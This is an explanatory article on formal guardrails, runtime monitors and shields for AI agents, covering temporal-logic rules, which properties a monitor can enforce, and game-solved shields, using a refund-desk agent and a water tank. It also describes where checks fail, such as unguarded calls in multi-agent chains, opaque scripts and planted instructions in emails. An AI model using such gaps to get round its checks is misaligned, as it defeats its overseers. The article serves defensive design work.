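# Safety shields, runtime monitors and formal guardrails for AI agents: what must be specified and what must be observed

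## Agents, traces and the devices that check them

An AI agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives the result. Many current agents are language models with access to software tools. The model writes a request such as "refund order 1182", and ordinary code carries it out. An older kind of agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward (reinforcement learning) and may fly a drone or play a game. In both kinds, a trained neural network usually chooses the action, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network what it will choose in every case.

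One response is to leave the network as it is and add a second, much simpler program. This program checks the agent's actions against explicit rules and can block or replace an action that breaks one. Security engineers described this arrangement for shared military computers in 1972. From around 2000, researchers in runtime verification, the study of how to check programs while they run, worked out how to generate such checkers automatically from logical formulas. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) brought the approach to learning agents, and several groups applied it to language models that call tools in 2025 and 2026.

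### The agent loop and the places for a check

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, the documentation for a kit for building agents on the Claude models, describes the cycle such an agent follows. The host software sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions, descriptions of available tools and the conversation so far. The model replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. The host runs the function and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model replies without a tool call.

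The host, not the model, accesses the order database and the payment system, so a check can run after the model requests a call and before the host executes it. Anthropic's kit lets a developer's code intercept, change or block a call at that point. If a call is blocked, the model receives a rejection message instead of the result, and it typically tries something else or reports that it could not proceed.

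OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes checks on the user's input before the main model runs, on a tool's arguments and results, and on the final answer. It also describes a pause in which a person approves or rejects a sensitive call. A check on a tool's result comes too late to stop a payment the tool has already made, but it can still protect the next step. In Anthropic's kit, such a check can replace the tool's output before the model reads it, which helps when a web page or an email contains planted instructions.

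Reinforcement learning agents follow the same loop, though its parts have different names. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks. The drone picks north, east, south or west, the wind may push it off course, and the environment returns a new position and a reward. Here too, the check happens after the drone chooses a direction and before it moves.

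### A refund desk and its trace

Take an online shop whose customer-service agent looks up orders, issues refunds and now and then pays a small sum such as return postage. The shop has three rules: "authenticate before reading an order", "refund only to the original payment method" and "a new payee needs approval". A payee is new when the shop has no record of the account, and approval has to come from an employee. One conversation might leave this record:

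| No. | Event | Details |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `message` | Customer reports that the kettle in order 1182 arrived broken, asks for a refund, and wants the $6 return postage sent to account 9052, which belongs to a sister |
| 2 | `authenticate` | Customer C17: success |
| 3 | `read_order` | Order 1182: belongs to C17, $40, paid with card 4401 |
| 4 | `refund` | Order 1182, $40, to card 4401: done |
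| 5 | `approve` | Employee E3 accepts account 9052 as a payee |
| 6 | `pay` | $6 to account 9052: done |

Each line is an event, and the ordered record of a run's events is its trace. (To save space, calls share a line with their results. A check that is supposed to prevent anything has to run when the call exists and the result does not.)

This trace obeys all three rules. Swapping events 2 and 3 would break the first, and deleting event 5 would break the third, even though each remaining call would itself be unchanged. A refund to a different card, however, would break the second rule regardless of what came earlier.

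Agents do make this kind of mistake. The retail policy in *τ²-bench*, a widely used test with simulated customers, requires refunds to go to the original payment method or to a gift card already in the customer's profile. *LedgerAgent* (2026) reproduces a run in which a customer returned a $989.70 tablet and asked for the refund on a Mastercard. The agent looked up the order, which showed payment by gift card, but still offered to refund the Mastercard.

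A trace covers only outward behaviour. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, state that their checkers read messages, tool calls and tool results, and neither observe nor constrain the model's reasoning. Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that this is the method's attraction, because a language model is opaque, its output varies and its makers keep updating it, so proving things about it in advance is impractical, but its observable behaviour can still be checked.

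### Rules as formulas

To check a trace mechanically, someone has to turn the shop's rules into a specification, a formal statement of which traces are allowed. Its basic parts are predicates, conditions that are true or false at a given event, such as `authenticated` or `read_order`. Temporal operators relate the events to one another, and four of them are enough to express many rules.

"Always", often written □, requires a condition to hold at every event. "Once in the past" holds if the condition was true at the current event or any earlier one. Together they give the first rule:

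`always (read_order → once authenticated)`

The arrow means "only if" here: whenever the agent reads an order, an authentication must already have happened. *On Safety Properties and Their Monitoring* (2012) gives the same pattern as the general way to write "a before b". "Until" yields a near-equivalent that looks forward from the start of the run:

`(not read_order) until authenticated`

The two formulas part company over a customer who asks about opening hours and leaves. Under the usual definition "until" also requires the second condition to come true at some point, so this harmless conversation, in which nobody ever authenticates, fails the second formula and passes the first. "Eventually" (◇) requires something to happen now or later, as in a rule that every customer gets an answer:

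`always (message → eventually reply)`

Havelund and Roşu, in *Synthesizing Monitors for Safety Properties*, define the operators that look back exactly and show why programs can check them efficiently. "Once F" is true at the current event if F is true there, or if "once F" was already true one event ago. A program can therefore check it by storing a single bit instead of all the earlier events. They define "F since G" in the same style, to mean that G held at some point and F has held at every event after it. The shop would want `(not logged_out) since authenticated` if a session can end halfway through a conversation.

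The payee rule needs one more thing, because an approval for one account should not excuse a payment to another. The formula has to carry data:

`always, for every account p: (pay(p) and new(p) → once approved(p))`

A worked example from Kekatos and colleagues shows how much this matters. They took a recorded run with four calls: a database search, a read, a confirmation and a deletion. Their conversion dropped the two read-only calls and left two events, an approval and a destructive action, both labelled with the run's number. The monitor correctly reported no violation of the rule "a destructive action needs an earlier approval". But because the labels identified only the run, any earlier approval in it would have satisfied the rule, including approval to delete something else. To tie an action to a particular object, they use formulas with variables, like the one for payees.

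### Guardrail, monitor, shield

People use the terms "shield", "monitor" and "guardrail" loosely. The devices are easier to tell apart by what each takes as input and what its makers can guarantee about its output.

"Guardrail" is the broadest term and covers any check around a model or agent. On its own it promises very little. OpenAI's example is a second language model that reads the user's message, decides whether it asks for help with maths homework, and stops the run if so. A formal guardrail is narrower: it evaluates an explicit specification by a fixed procedure. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built one in Lean, a programming language whose compiler also checks mathematical proofs. It takes the proposed call, facts from the live database and the history of earlier events, and returns "allow" or "deny". Policy authors write permits, requirements and forbids,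 and the device combines them like this:

`allow = (some permit holds) and (every requirement holds) and (no forbid holds) and (no error occurred)`

The last clause means that a missing or malformed record leads to a denial. The shop's refund rule would be a requirement to fetch the payment method from the order's record and compare it with the destination in the proposed call. The rule needs no history, so even a guardrail without memory could enforce it.

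A monitor does need history. Leucker and Schallhart (2008), in *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification*, define it as a device that "reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". It may work online, while the system runs, or offline on a recording. What it promises is a correct verdict on the trace it was given, and in the basic form it stops nothing. An enforcing monitor also has power over the next action. *Sapien* (2026) states the test for that case neatly: append the proposed call to the calls made so far, and permit it only if the longer sequence could still be the beginning of an allowed one. The authentication and payee rules belong here. (The categories overlap. *LEANGUARD* calls its device a guardrail, and since the device keeps a history and blocks calls, it is an enforcing monitor as well.)

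A shield needs a model of how the environment can respond as well as a specification. Könighofer and colleagues count an action as safe only if the agent can stay within the specification afterwards, whatever the environment does next. A shield with absolute guarantees keeps the agent out of forbidden states and still allows every action that is safe in this sense. It can sit before the agent and offer a list of safe actions, or after it and overwrite an unsafe choice. Both guarantees are relative to the model, so the shield cannot protect against anything relevant to safety that the model omits.

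With the shop's three rules, a shield would add nothing to an enforcing monitor, because each rule only forbids an action until some condition holds, and the agent can always send a polite message instead. This changes if a fourth rule requires a promised payment to leave the same day. At six in the evening, the agent promises postage to a new payee, but the only employees who can approve payees have gone home. A monitor would allow the promise because it breaks no rule when the agent makes it. By midnight, the agent must either pay without approval or break the promise. A shield whose model included the employees' working hours would have blocked the promise.

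### Asking a language model to judge

An easier alternative to these methods is to give another language model the rules in plain English and ask whether the agent followed them. *trajectory-judge* (2026) does this with eight rules for a refund agent. Several would be easy to write in logic, such as the rule that the agent must verify the customer's identity before acting on the order. The last rule, that the agent's closing reply may assert only what its observations support, would be harder to formalize, but a language model can at least attempt to check it. It can also weigh facts that a rule's writers did not anticipate. If the customer mentions that card 4401 was stolen last week, that card still satisfies the formal refund rule, but the language model might well object.

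A judge lacks a fixed relation between trace and verdict. Engineers can remove the randomness, as *trajectory-judge* does for its single judge, and the same prompt should then get the same answer. But without a stated rule, nobody can derive beforehand what answer a slightly reworded conversation would get. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *VIGIL* that judges see the whole run but work offline, without a deterministic verdict that could block a pending call. Their point about determinism seems right, but whether a judge works offline depends on the set-up. OpenAI's homework check, for example, is a model that blocks requests live.

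Sankar and colleagues used both methods side by side and acknowledge the trade-offs. Their judge covered requirements that the formal policy left out, but it could overlook trusted evidence that the formal check uses. For one of the tested agents, the judge was the same model as the agent, so the model was evaluating its own output. *Sapien* can combine the two methods by having a formal policy pass individual predicates to a language-model classifier. A fixed procedure then checks the order of events, and the classifier judges the meaning of a text.

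### The reference monitor

Security engineers measure such devices by a standard from Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), a report to the US Air Force on computers that users with different clearances had to share. The threat was a malicious user with legitimate access, which closely resembles an agent that holds real credentials and has just read an attacker's email. The report proposed a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. It set three requirements for the mechanism that does this checking.

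- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson used a Honeywell machine of the time to show how a checking mechanism can fail. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was mostly suspended while the operating system worked on users' behalf. Treating the operating system itself as the checking mechanism would not have solved the problem, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had broken into it repeatedly.

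The requirements carry over to agents with little change. The second, which security engineers call complete mediation, can fail when several agents work together. OpenAI warns that input guardrails run only for the first agent in a chain and output guardrails only for the agent that gives the final answer. If a shop split its refund desk into several cooperating agents and relied on those two checks, the refund call itself would be unguarded. OpenAI advises putting the check next to the tool that causes the effect. Even then, Li and colleagues point out, their monitor cannot check what happens inside an opaque script, because none of it appears as a tool call.

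To prevent tampering, Sankar and colleagues keep the agent away from the rules, the proofs and the approval records, so it can only propose calls. Their policies for three *τ²-bench* domains total 583 lines, which a person can read in an afternoon, although the code that fetches facts from the database needs the same scrutiny. A language-model judge is too large to meet the size requirement.

Anderson also listed what the concept assumes, beginning with the positive identification of every user. At the refund desk, the predicate `authenticated` represents this assumption, and the first rule depends entirely on it. Sankar and colleagues' theorem has similar conditions. It states that if the evidence faithfully reflects the real database and every consequential call passes through the check, the agent cannot cause a change that the formal policy denies. It does not establish that the policy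 is right. A flawless checker at the refund desk would still allow a payment to a thief if the shop forgot to count gift cards as payees, or if the log recorded an approval without the account it was for. So what must people specify, and what must the log record, before such a device guarantees anything?

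## What a monitor can decide and enforce from a single run

No monitor can enforce certain rules, even if they are carefully written and the log is complete. A monitor must base its verdict only on the events of a single run up to the present. The main results on which rules this excludes date from 1985 to 2012, well before language models called tools, but they apply almost unchanged to the refund desk.

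### Safety, liveness and bad prefixes

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats a run as an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state) and a property as the set of runs that comply with it. It defines two kinds of property. In the definitions below, σ is a whole run, α is a finite beginning and β is a continuation.

- P is a safety property if every σ that violates P has a finite beginning α such that αβ violates P for every β.
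- P is a liveness property if every finite α has some β such that αβ satisfies P.

The α in the definition of safety is usually called a bad prefix. "Authenticate before reading an order" is a safety property because an agent that reads an order without authenticating violates it at an identifiable event, and authenticating afterwards does not undo the violation. "Every customer gets an answer" is a liveness property because the agent could still reply, however long a customer has waited.

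Many rules combine a safety property with a liveness property. The "until" version of the authentication rule, for instance, requires that no reading happens before authentication (safety) and that authentication eventually happens (liveness). The run in which the customer asked only about opening hours violated just the liveness part.

Alpern and Schneider prove that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. Let S contain every run without a bad prefix, and let L contain every run that satisfies P or has a bad prefix. The runs in both sets are then the runs that satisfy P. S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because any finite trace either has a continuation that satisfies P or is a bad prefix, in which case all its continuations are in L. So every rule has a part whose violation a monitor could detect, although for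 some rules no run can violate that part.

### From a formula to an automaton

A monitor for a safety property has to recognize bad prefixes as they occur, and a very small machine is often enough. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) calls such a machine a security automaton. It has states, a starting state, and transitions that determine the next state from the current state and event. If the current state has no transition for an event, the automaton rejects the run. For example, a policy that forbids a program to send messages after it has read a file needs two states.

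The authentication rule also needs two states. The monitor tracks "once authenticated" with a single stored bit, whose two values are the states N (not authenticated) and A (authenticated).

- In N, a successful `authenticate` leads to A, `read_order` has no transition, and every other event leads back to N.
- In A, every event leads back to A.

Here is the automaton on the refund desk's trace, and on the same trace with events 2 and 3 swapped:

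| Step | Original trace | State after | Swapped trace | State after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `message` | N | `message` | N |
| 2 | `authenticate` | A | `read_order` | none: rejected |
| 3 | `read_order` | A | `authenticate` | (already rejected) |
| 4–6 | `refund`, `approve`, `pay` | A | | |

An enforcing monitor takes the same step before the host executes the call. It would block `read_order` while the state is still N, and the agent could then authenticate and retry.

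The payee rule needs more than two states because the automaton must track which accounts an employee has approved. Schneider writes such automata with variables instead of a diagram. Here, `approve(p)` adds p to a set, and `pay(p)` for a new payee has a transition only if p is in the set. Because the number of accounts is unlimited, the automaton has infinitely many possible states, but the set is small in any one conversation. Schneider thinks real security policies need only modest memory, although richer rule languages can require more. Separate automata can run side by side and enforce all their rules, so the shop can keep three small ones that people can read.

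All this assumes that the event `read_order` covers every way of reading an order. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep inside it, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. At the refund desk, a search tool that also returns order summaries would be another way to read an order.

### Satisfied, violated or undecided

If a monitor had only two verdicts, a "pass" on an unfinished run could mean either that a violation is no longer possible or that none has happened yet. In a 2011 paper, Leucker, Schallhart and Andreas Bauer defined three verdicts instead: "satisfied" if every continuation of the run complies with the specification, "violated" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

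On the original trace, the authentication rule is undecided after event 1 and satisfied after event 2. Nothing later in the conversation can violate it, so the shop could switch that monitor off. The payee rule never becomes satisfied, because another new account may always appear. It stays undecided unless a later event violates it.

No finite trace can settle the rule `always (message → eventually reply)`. Whatever has happened so far, the agent could answer every open message and the customer could then send no more, which would satisfy the rule. The customer could also send another message that the agent never answers, which would violate it. The monitor's verdict is therefore "undecided" at every event of every run, so there is no point in running it.

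Monitors are useful for some liveness properties. For example, a monitor can report "the customer eventually authenticates" as satisfied as soon as it happens. It can't decide the reply rule because that rule combines "always" with "eventually".

A practical solution is to log the end of the conversation as an event. The rule "No conversation closes with an unanswered message" then has a bad prefix, so a monitor can detect a violation. Whether the monitor can prevent one depends on who closes the conversation.

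### What a monitor can enforce by halting the run

Detecting a violation is of limited use after the payment has gone through. Schneider therefore considers a monitor that checks each step before it happens and can respond only by halting the system. His argument that such a monitor enforces only safety properties has three premises.

1. The monitor judges each run by itself. The rule must therefore be a test that single runs pass or fail.
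2. The monitor has no information about the future. If a finite trace fails the test, the monitor must not let it happen, even if some continuation would pass, because the run might end right there. So a trace that fails can have no continuation that passes.
3. If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

Any run that breaks the rule has a finite beginning that already fails (premise 3), and every continuation of that beginning also fails (premise 2), so the rule is by definition a safety property.

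By this argument, a halting monitor could enforce "every complaint is eventually answered" only by ending the conversation before the customer could complain. Right after a complaint, the trace contains an unanswered complaint and would fail if the run ended then. In Schneider's commercial example of the same limit, an automaton can forbid a seller who has taken payment to do anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, since the seller can stop.

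"Every complaint is answered within five steps", by contrast, is a safety property, because it has a bad prefix, namely a complaint followed by five steps without a reply. A monitor can enforce it by halting the agent before the fifth step. The rule then holds only because the five steps never took place, so enforcing it doesn't guarantee that the customer gets an answer.

Agent kits usually reject a forbidden call and let the model continue. This is less disruptive than halting the run, and it works just as well for the shop's three original rules. But Schneider points out that a monitor that always had to let the system continue could enforce fewer rules, and his example is a limit on the number of steps. After four steps, the host can refuse everything except a reply, but the model may keep proposing other calls. If refused calls count as steps, the model then breaks the rule, and if they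 don't, the conversation may never end. The host therefore needs to be able to stop the run or send its own reply.

### Holding actions back and putting actions in

Schneider's monitor cannot send a reply of its own. *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies monitors that can change a program's sequence of actions before they take effect. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop individual actions, an insertion automaton can add actions, and an edit automaton can do both.

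Whether the extra powers let a monitor enforce more rules depends on the other requirements it must meet. Ligatti and colleagues require that the monitor's output always obeys the rule (soundness) and that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys it (transparency). In the strict version of transparency, which they call precise enforcement, the monitor must pass on each action of a compliant run before it processes the next one. Under that condition, even edit automata can enforce only safety properties if the program may produce any sequence of actions.

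A monitor that enforces a rule can avoid altering compliant runs only if no continuation can repair a trace that breaks the rule. Suppose one could. The run might end before the repair, so the monitor has to alter something. If the repairing continuation then arrives, the monitor has altered a run that complied.

A monitor can enforce more properties if it can hold actions back and release them later. It suppresses all actions until the sequence so far obeys the rule, then emits them together. Ligatti and colleagues prove that an edit automaton can enforce any property this way on runs of finite length. In their example, an agent in a market takes apples and pays for them, in either order. If the agent takes the apples first, the monitor holds back that action until the agent pays, then emits both. If the agent moves on to something else without paying, the monitor issues a warning and aborts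 the transaction.

Only some of a tool-using agent's actions allow this flexibility. Ligatti and colleagues say the strict version is often the right one for interactive programs, in which an action must return a value before the program can continue. A call to `read_order` is like that, because the agent can do nothing sensible until it has the order. With a confirmation email, the host can queue it, tell the model so, and send it once the refund has gone through. But the model may act differently on "queued" than on "sent". Whoever builds the system has to decide which sequences count as equivalent, because the theorem doesn't specify this.

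A monitor cannot insert an action if it lacks the necessary data, such as a password, to use one of Ligatti and colleagues' examples. So the refund desk's monitor cannot supply a missing `authenticate` or an employee's approval. But it could insert the sentence "we have received your complaint", which would satisfy a carelessly written reply rule.

The recipe for enforcing any property cannot be used for "every complaint is eventually answered". It requires holding back the complaint until it can be released together with an answer, but the complaint comes from the customer, so no program at the shop can hold it back.

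### Events that a device can only observe

In *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), Basin, Jugé and colleagues note that the earlier work assumed a monitor could stop every action. They drop this assumption and distinguish controllable events, which the monitor can prevent, from events it can only observe, of which clock ticks are the standard example. Schneider had already shown that a limit in seconds on how long a user waits for a resource is a safety property that no halting monitor can enforce, because halting the program does not stop the clock.

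At the refund desk the host controls `read_order`, `refund` and `pay`. It can only observe the customer's messages, the employees' decisions and the time.

Basin and colleagues then give conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. A halting monitor can enforce a rule if and only if three things hold:

- every violating run has a bad prefix that does not end in an event the monitor can only observe;
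- a program can decide, for any finite trace, whether it is the beginning of a compliant run;
- the empty trace complies.

Two similar rules from their paper differ in whether a monitor can enforce them. "No login for at least three time units after a failure" is enforceable: the monitor cannot prevent the failure, but it can refuse logins until enough ticks have passed. "Deliver within three time units of a request" is not enforceable, because a run with three ticks after a request and no delivery still complies, so the monitor must allow it. The fourth tick then breaks the rule, and the monitor cannot prevent a tick.

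A rule written as a deterministic automaton is easy to check by eye, by finding each state where an event has no transition and asking whether the host can stop that event. In the authentication automaton, the only missing transition is `read_order` in state N, which the host can stop, so the rule is enforceable. A program can do the check for any finite automaton, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, so known methods can take exponential time in the worst case. Time limits in the rule make the check harder, and no program can do it in every case for automata with an unbounded stack.

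This also settles what should count as a step in "answered within five steps". If only the agent's calls count, the host can prevent a violation by refusing the call that would cause it. If every event counts, a customer can break the rule by sending five more messages in a row, and no monitor can prevent that. "Answered within five minutes" fails for the same reason as the delivery rule.

Under the shop's rule that promised sums must be paid on the same day, a monitor that lets every compliant run proceed has to allow a promise to a new payee as long as an approval might still arrive. If none does, the rule is broken at midnight, an event the monitor can observe but not prevent. The shop could adopt a stricter rule that forbids promises to payees without prior approval. Schneider notes that enforcing a stricter rule always enforces the original one as well but also stops harmless runs, and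 that the strictest possible rule allows nothing.

### Rules that compare several runs

The work described so far keeps Schneider's premise 1, but some rules violate it. Suppose the shop requires that nothing about customer C18 may influence what the agent tells customer C17, a kind of rule security researchers call non-interference. In one run, the agent opens one of C18's orders and then offers C17 a $20 voucher. Whether the order influenced the offer depends on what the agent would have offered if the order had been different, and the trace does not contain that run.

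Schneider argues, roughly, that no test on single runs can capture the rule that a voucher must not reveal the size of an order. If an agent can produce every combination of order size and voucher, the voucher reveals nothing, and the agent complies. Suppose a second agent can produce only some of those runs, the ones in which a large order gets a $20 voucher and a small order gets none. Its vouchers reveal the order size, so it violates the rule. But a test on single runs would have to pass the second agent, because each of its runs is also a run of the first.

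Michael Clarkson and Schneider later introduced the term hyperproperty for a requirement on a whole set of runs. A requirement on an average can also be a hyperproperty. The slide deck *Science of Security Historical Perspective* lists "average execution time is three seconds" among the policies that run-time monitors cannot enforce, along with the requirement that one value not correlate with another.

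In practice, people enforce a stricter safety property instead. The refund desk could allow the agent to open only the authenticated customer's orders. If the agent has no other route to C18's data, including memory from earlier conversations, that data can't influence the offer. However, the agent can then no longer open C18's order for an innocent reason, such as checking whether a parcel for C17 went to the wrong address. Testers can also replay a conversation with C18's order changed and compare the answers. With a language model they need many replays, because its answers may vary even when nothing has changed. Such a test estimates the influence but doesn't block it.

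### Checking the workflow before it runs

Premise 2, the lack of information about the future, also has an alternative, which is to examine a program's possible runs in advance. Schneider excludes compilers and theorem provers from his analysis because they do this. It is feasible for some agents because several popular frameworks have developers lay out an agent's work as a graph. The nodes are steps such as a model call, a tool or a human approval, and the edges are the permitted transitions. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, March 2026) extracts such graphs automatically from four frameworks and checks them before the agent starts.

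The method reuses the automata from above. The checker pairs each graph node with an automaton state, starting from the first node and the starting state, and follows every edge, updating both halves of the pair. If it reaches a pair in which the automaton rejects, the path to that pair is an example of how the rule can fail. Suppose a developer adds a shortcut to the refund desk that takes returning customers straight from the greeting to the order lookup. The checker reaches `read_order` with the automaton still in N and prints the path. A run-time monitor would catch the same fault, but only when a returning customer appeared.

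Xavier and colleagues tested this on 18 workflows and 15 rules that they wrote themselves. They also ran the same automata over ten random traces per workflow. The advance check found every violation of the forbidden-tool and follow-up rules that appeared in the traces. It also found a missing human review after drafting an email, a violation that by chance did not appear in the random traces. Five workflows had faults in the graph itself. In one, brainstorming agents took turns forever with no path to an exit, which no monitor could establish from a finite trace. The researchers planted typical faults in these workflows, so the results show that the tool works but not how common such faults are.

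By the paper's definition, the automaton for the rule `deploy -> F approve` rejects only when a second deployment occurs before an approval, so an agent that deploys once and never gets approval passes. Because F usually means "eventually", a reader would expect a liveness property that requires approval at some point after deployment. The translation turns the rule into a safety property, which makes it checkable but changes what it requires.

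The advance check treats every path in the graph as possible, including paths that the routing conditions rule out. It therefore misses no violation that the graph permits, but it can raise false alarms. Xavier and colleagues did not measure how many it raises.

This limitation makes the check useless for an agent that chooses its own next step. The refund desk uses the ordinary loop, in which the model may request any tool at any turn. Its graph is a single model node with an edge to every tool and an edge back from each, so every order of calls is a possible path, including those that start with `read_order`. The check will report that the agent could break the authentication rule, and it will report the same for any other rule about the order of tool calls. The information needed to tell a good run from a bad one doesn't exist until the model chooses. Xavier and colleagues acknowledge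 that their guarantees also lapse when a framework lets agents add steps or other agents during a run, unless someone checks the new graph. If an agent writes out a complete plan before acting, the host could check that plan, but the result holds only while the agent follows it.

Fixed code around the model can still extend what a monitor can enforce. Ligatti and colleagues describe a system that first adds instructions to every program so that it closes all open files before it exits. "Every open file is closed by the end" is not a safety property, yet a monitor that can only halt programs can let one open a file, because the added code is certain to close it. Similarly, if ordinary code at the refund desk sends a receipt after every refund, whatever the model does next, the monitor can allow the refund without waiting to see whether the model sends one.

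## Shields: keeping a safe action available

Blocking a forbidden action is only useful if the agent can do something else instead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives an example in which it can't. An agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save heating energy. While the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second. Users draw 0 to 1 litre per second. The tank must never run dry or overflow, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear.

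Suppose the agent closes the valve when the tank holds 3 litres, which breaks no rule. Two seconds later the tank may be down to 1 litre. Keeping the valve closed for another second may empty the tank, but opening it sooner breaks the three-second rule. A monitor that intervenes only at the last action before a violation can block either choice but has no safe action to substitute. It needed to intervene two seconds earlier, when the agent closed the valve, and that requires information about how fast the tank can drain.

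### Solving a safety game

This knowledge comes from a model of the environment. A program computes the shield in advance by treating the agent and the environment as opponents in a game. The agent picks an action, the environment responds in any way the model allows, and the agent loses if a rule is ever broken.

Each state of the game pairs a state of the specification automaton with a state of the model. In the water tank example, the automaton tracks the valve's position and how much longer the valve must stay there, and the model tracks the water level. The resulting game in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* has 602 states.

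The program then removes states from which the agent cannot be sure of staying safe:

`W₀ = all states in which no rule is broken`

`Wₖ₊₁ = all s in Wₖ with some action a such that next(s, a, e) is in Wₖ for every response e`

It repeats the second step until a round removes nothing. The remaining set W, called the winning region, is a fixed point, because applying the step again gives back the same set. In each state s of W, the shield permits exactly these actions:

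`safe(s) = all a such that next(s, a, e) is in W for every response e`

With levels in whole litres, the tank takes three rounds:

| Round | Removed with the valve closed | Removed with the valve open |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 litre, 1 or 2 seconds still to wait | 98 or 99 litres, 1 or 2 seconds still to wait |
| 2 | 2 litres, 2 seconds still to wait | 96 or 97 litres, 2 seconds still to wait |
| 3 | none | none |

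Round 1 removes the states in which the agent cannot rule out failure in the next second. At 98 litres with the valve stuck open, for example, 2 litres may flow in while nobody draws any. Round 2 removes the states in which the agent cannot rule out reaching one of those next. No round removes the state in which the tank holds 1 litre and the valve is closed but can be switched immediately, because the agent can open it, and then at least as much water flows in as out.

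The shield blocks closing the valve at 3 litres because that may lead to 2 litres with 2 seconds to wait, a state that round 2 removed. It allows closing at 4 litres. It also allows opening the valve at 93 litres but not at 94, because three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres.

By construction, every state in W has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action keeps the run in W. If the run starts in W and the environment behaves as the model allows, the shield always has a safe action to permit. If the starting state is not in W, no shield exists, and Könighofer and colleagues say the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible.

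The computation takes time proportional to the size of the game, but each additional variable multiplies the number of states. Engineers can leave out variables that don't affect safety, such as a delivery drone's destination. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods handle environments with billions of states, and warn that real applications may need far more.

The shield also blocks no more than it has to, a property called minimal interference. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* proves that whenever the shield blocks an action, there is some environment, consistent with the model and everything observed so far, in which that action could lead to a violation the agent could not reliably prevent afterwards.

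How much the shield blocks therefore depends on how much the engineers know about the inflow. If they know only that it never exceeds 5 litres per second, the shield has to forbid opening the valve above 84 litres, even if the real pump never delivers more than 2 litres per second. If they know only that it stays below about 33, opening the valve could cause an overflow at almost any level, and if it could reach 33, no shield exists. A cautious model preserves the guarantee, but it also makes the shield block actions that would have been safe.

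### Before or after the agent's choice

A shield that rules out unsafe actions before the agent chooses is easy to set up, because several standard learning algorithms have versions that accept a list of forbidden actions. The agent still chooses among the safe actions.

A shield that replaces unsafe actions after the agent chooses them works even if the agent is already trained and has no information about the shield. The shield can substitute any safe action, or the agent can submit a ranked list of actions from which the shield takes the first safe one.

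Replacing an agent's actions complicates learning. If the agent proposes to close the valve and the shield opens it instead, the reward that follows results from opening it, and Könighofer and colleagues recommend crediting that action. The designer must still decide what the agent should learn about its own proposal. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* considers two options. One is to penalize the proposal, which teaches the agent to avoid it but doesn't guarantee that it will. The other is to assign the proposal the reward earned by the replacement, which gives the agent no reason to avoid it. With either option, the shield has to stay on after training.

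The paper's experiments, the first with shielded learning agents, used small worlds:

- In two grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions without hitting walls or a moving opponent, or lingering on bombs. Computing the shields took 2 seconds and 0.6 seconds. Only the unshielded robots ever received negative rewards. In the larger world, only the robot that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalties for blocked ones found the best route.
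- A simulated car learned to drive around a block. Its shield received only the side on which a wall was less than 60 pixels away. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.
- In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield made a submarine surface before its oxygen ran out. The agent learned no faster or slower than without the shield. The agent saw only the screen, but the shield read the oxygen level directly from the simulator.
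- In the water tank, shielded and unshielded agents both found the best strategy, and the shielded ones got there much sooner.

In Könighofer and colleagues' newer demonstration, a drone delivers packages while a second drone is assumed to be trying to hit it. In results averaged over five training runs, the shielded drone learned much faster than the unshielded one and never collided. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, after many collisions.

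Shielding helps here because avoiding collisions is the hard part of the task and the shield handles it. Shielding can also hurt, because an agent sometimes learns something general from entering unsafe states, and a restrictive shield may keep it from the best strategy. An algorithm that is guaranteed to converge without a shield also converges with one, provided the shield's corrections don't change over time, because the shield and the environment together form another environment of the usual kind.

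### Accepting a small risk

A drone in gusty wind may have no action that is safe against every possible gust. A probabilistic shield replaces "whatever the environment does" with a limit on risk. It permits an action if, after that action, the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state within h steps is at most ε. A program computes these probabilities backwards from the end:

`risk(s, h) = minimum over actions a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · risk(s′, h − 1)`

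The risk is 1 in an unsafe state, and 0 in any other state when no steps remain.

In Könighofer and colleagues' grid of city blocks, a drone in cell 4A can fly north to cell 4B, but the wind may push it into a building. If the chance of that is 5%, and the drone can continue from 4B or neighbouring 3B without risk, then flying north from 4A carries a risk of 0.05. Flying east from 3A takes the drone to 4A 95% of the time and to 4B otherwise, so its risk is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. A shield with ε = 0.05 permits both moves, while one with ε = 0.03 blocks them and sends the drone north from 3A instead.

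The limit ε applies to each action separately, not to the whole flight. The shield assesses each action as if the agent will behave as safely as possible from then on, and it repeats this assumption at every step. Könighofer and colleagues point out that an agent can therefore take a permitted risk at every step and exceed the limit overall. With a new 5% risk at each of 20 steps, the chance of at least one crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A stricter design would count risks already taken, but such designs tend to be conservative and hard to compute.

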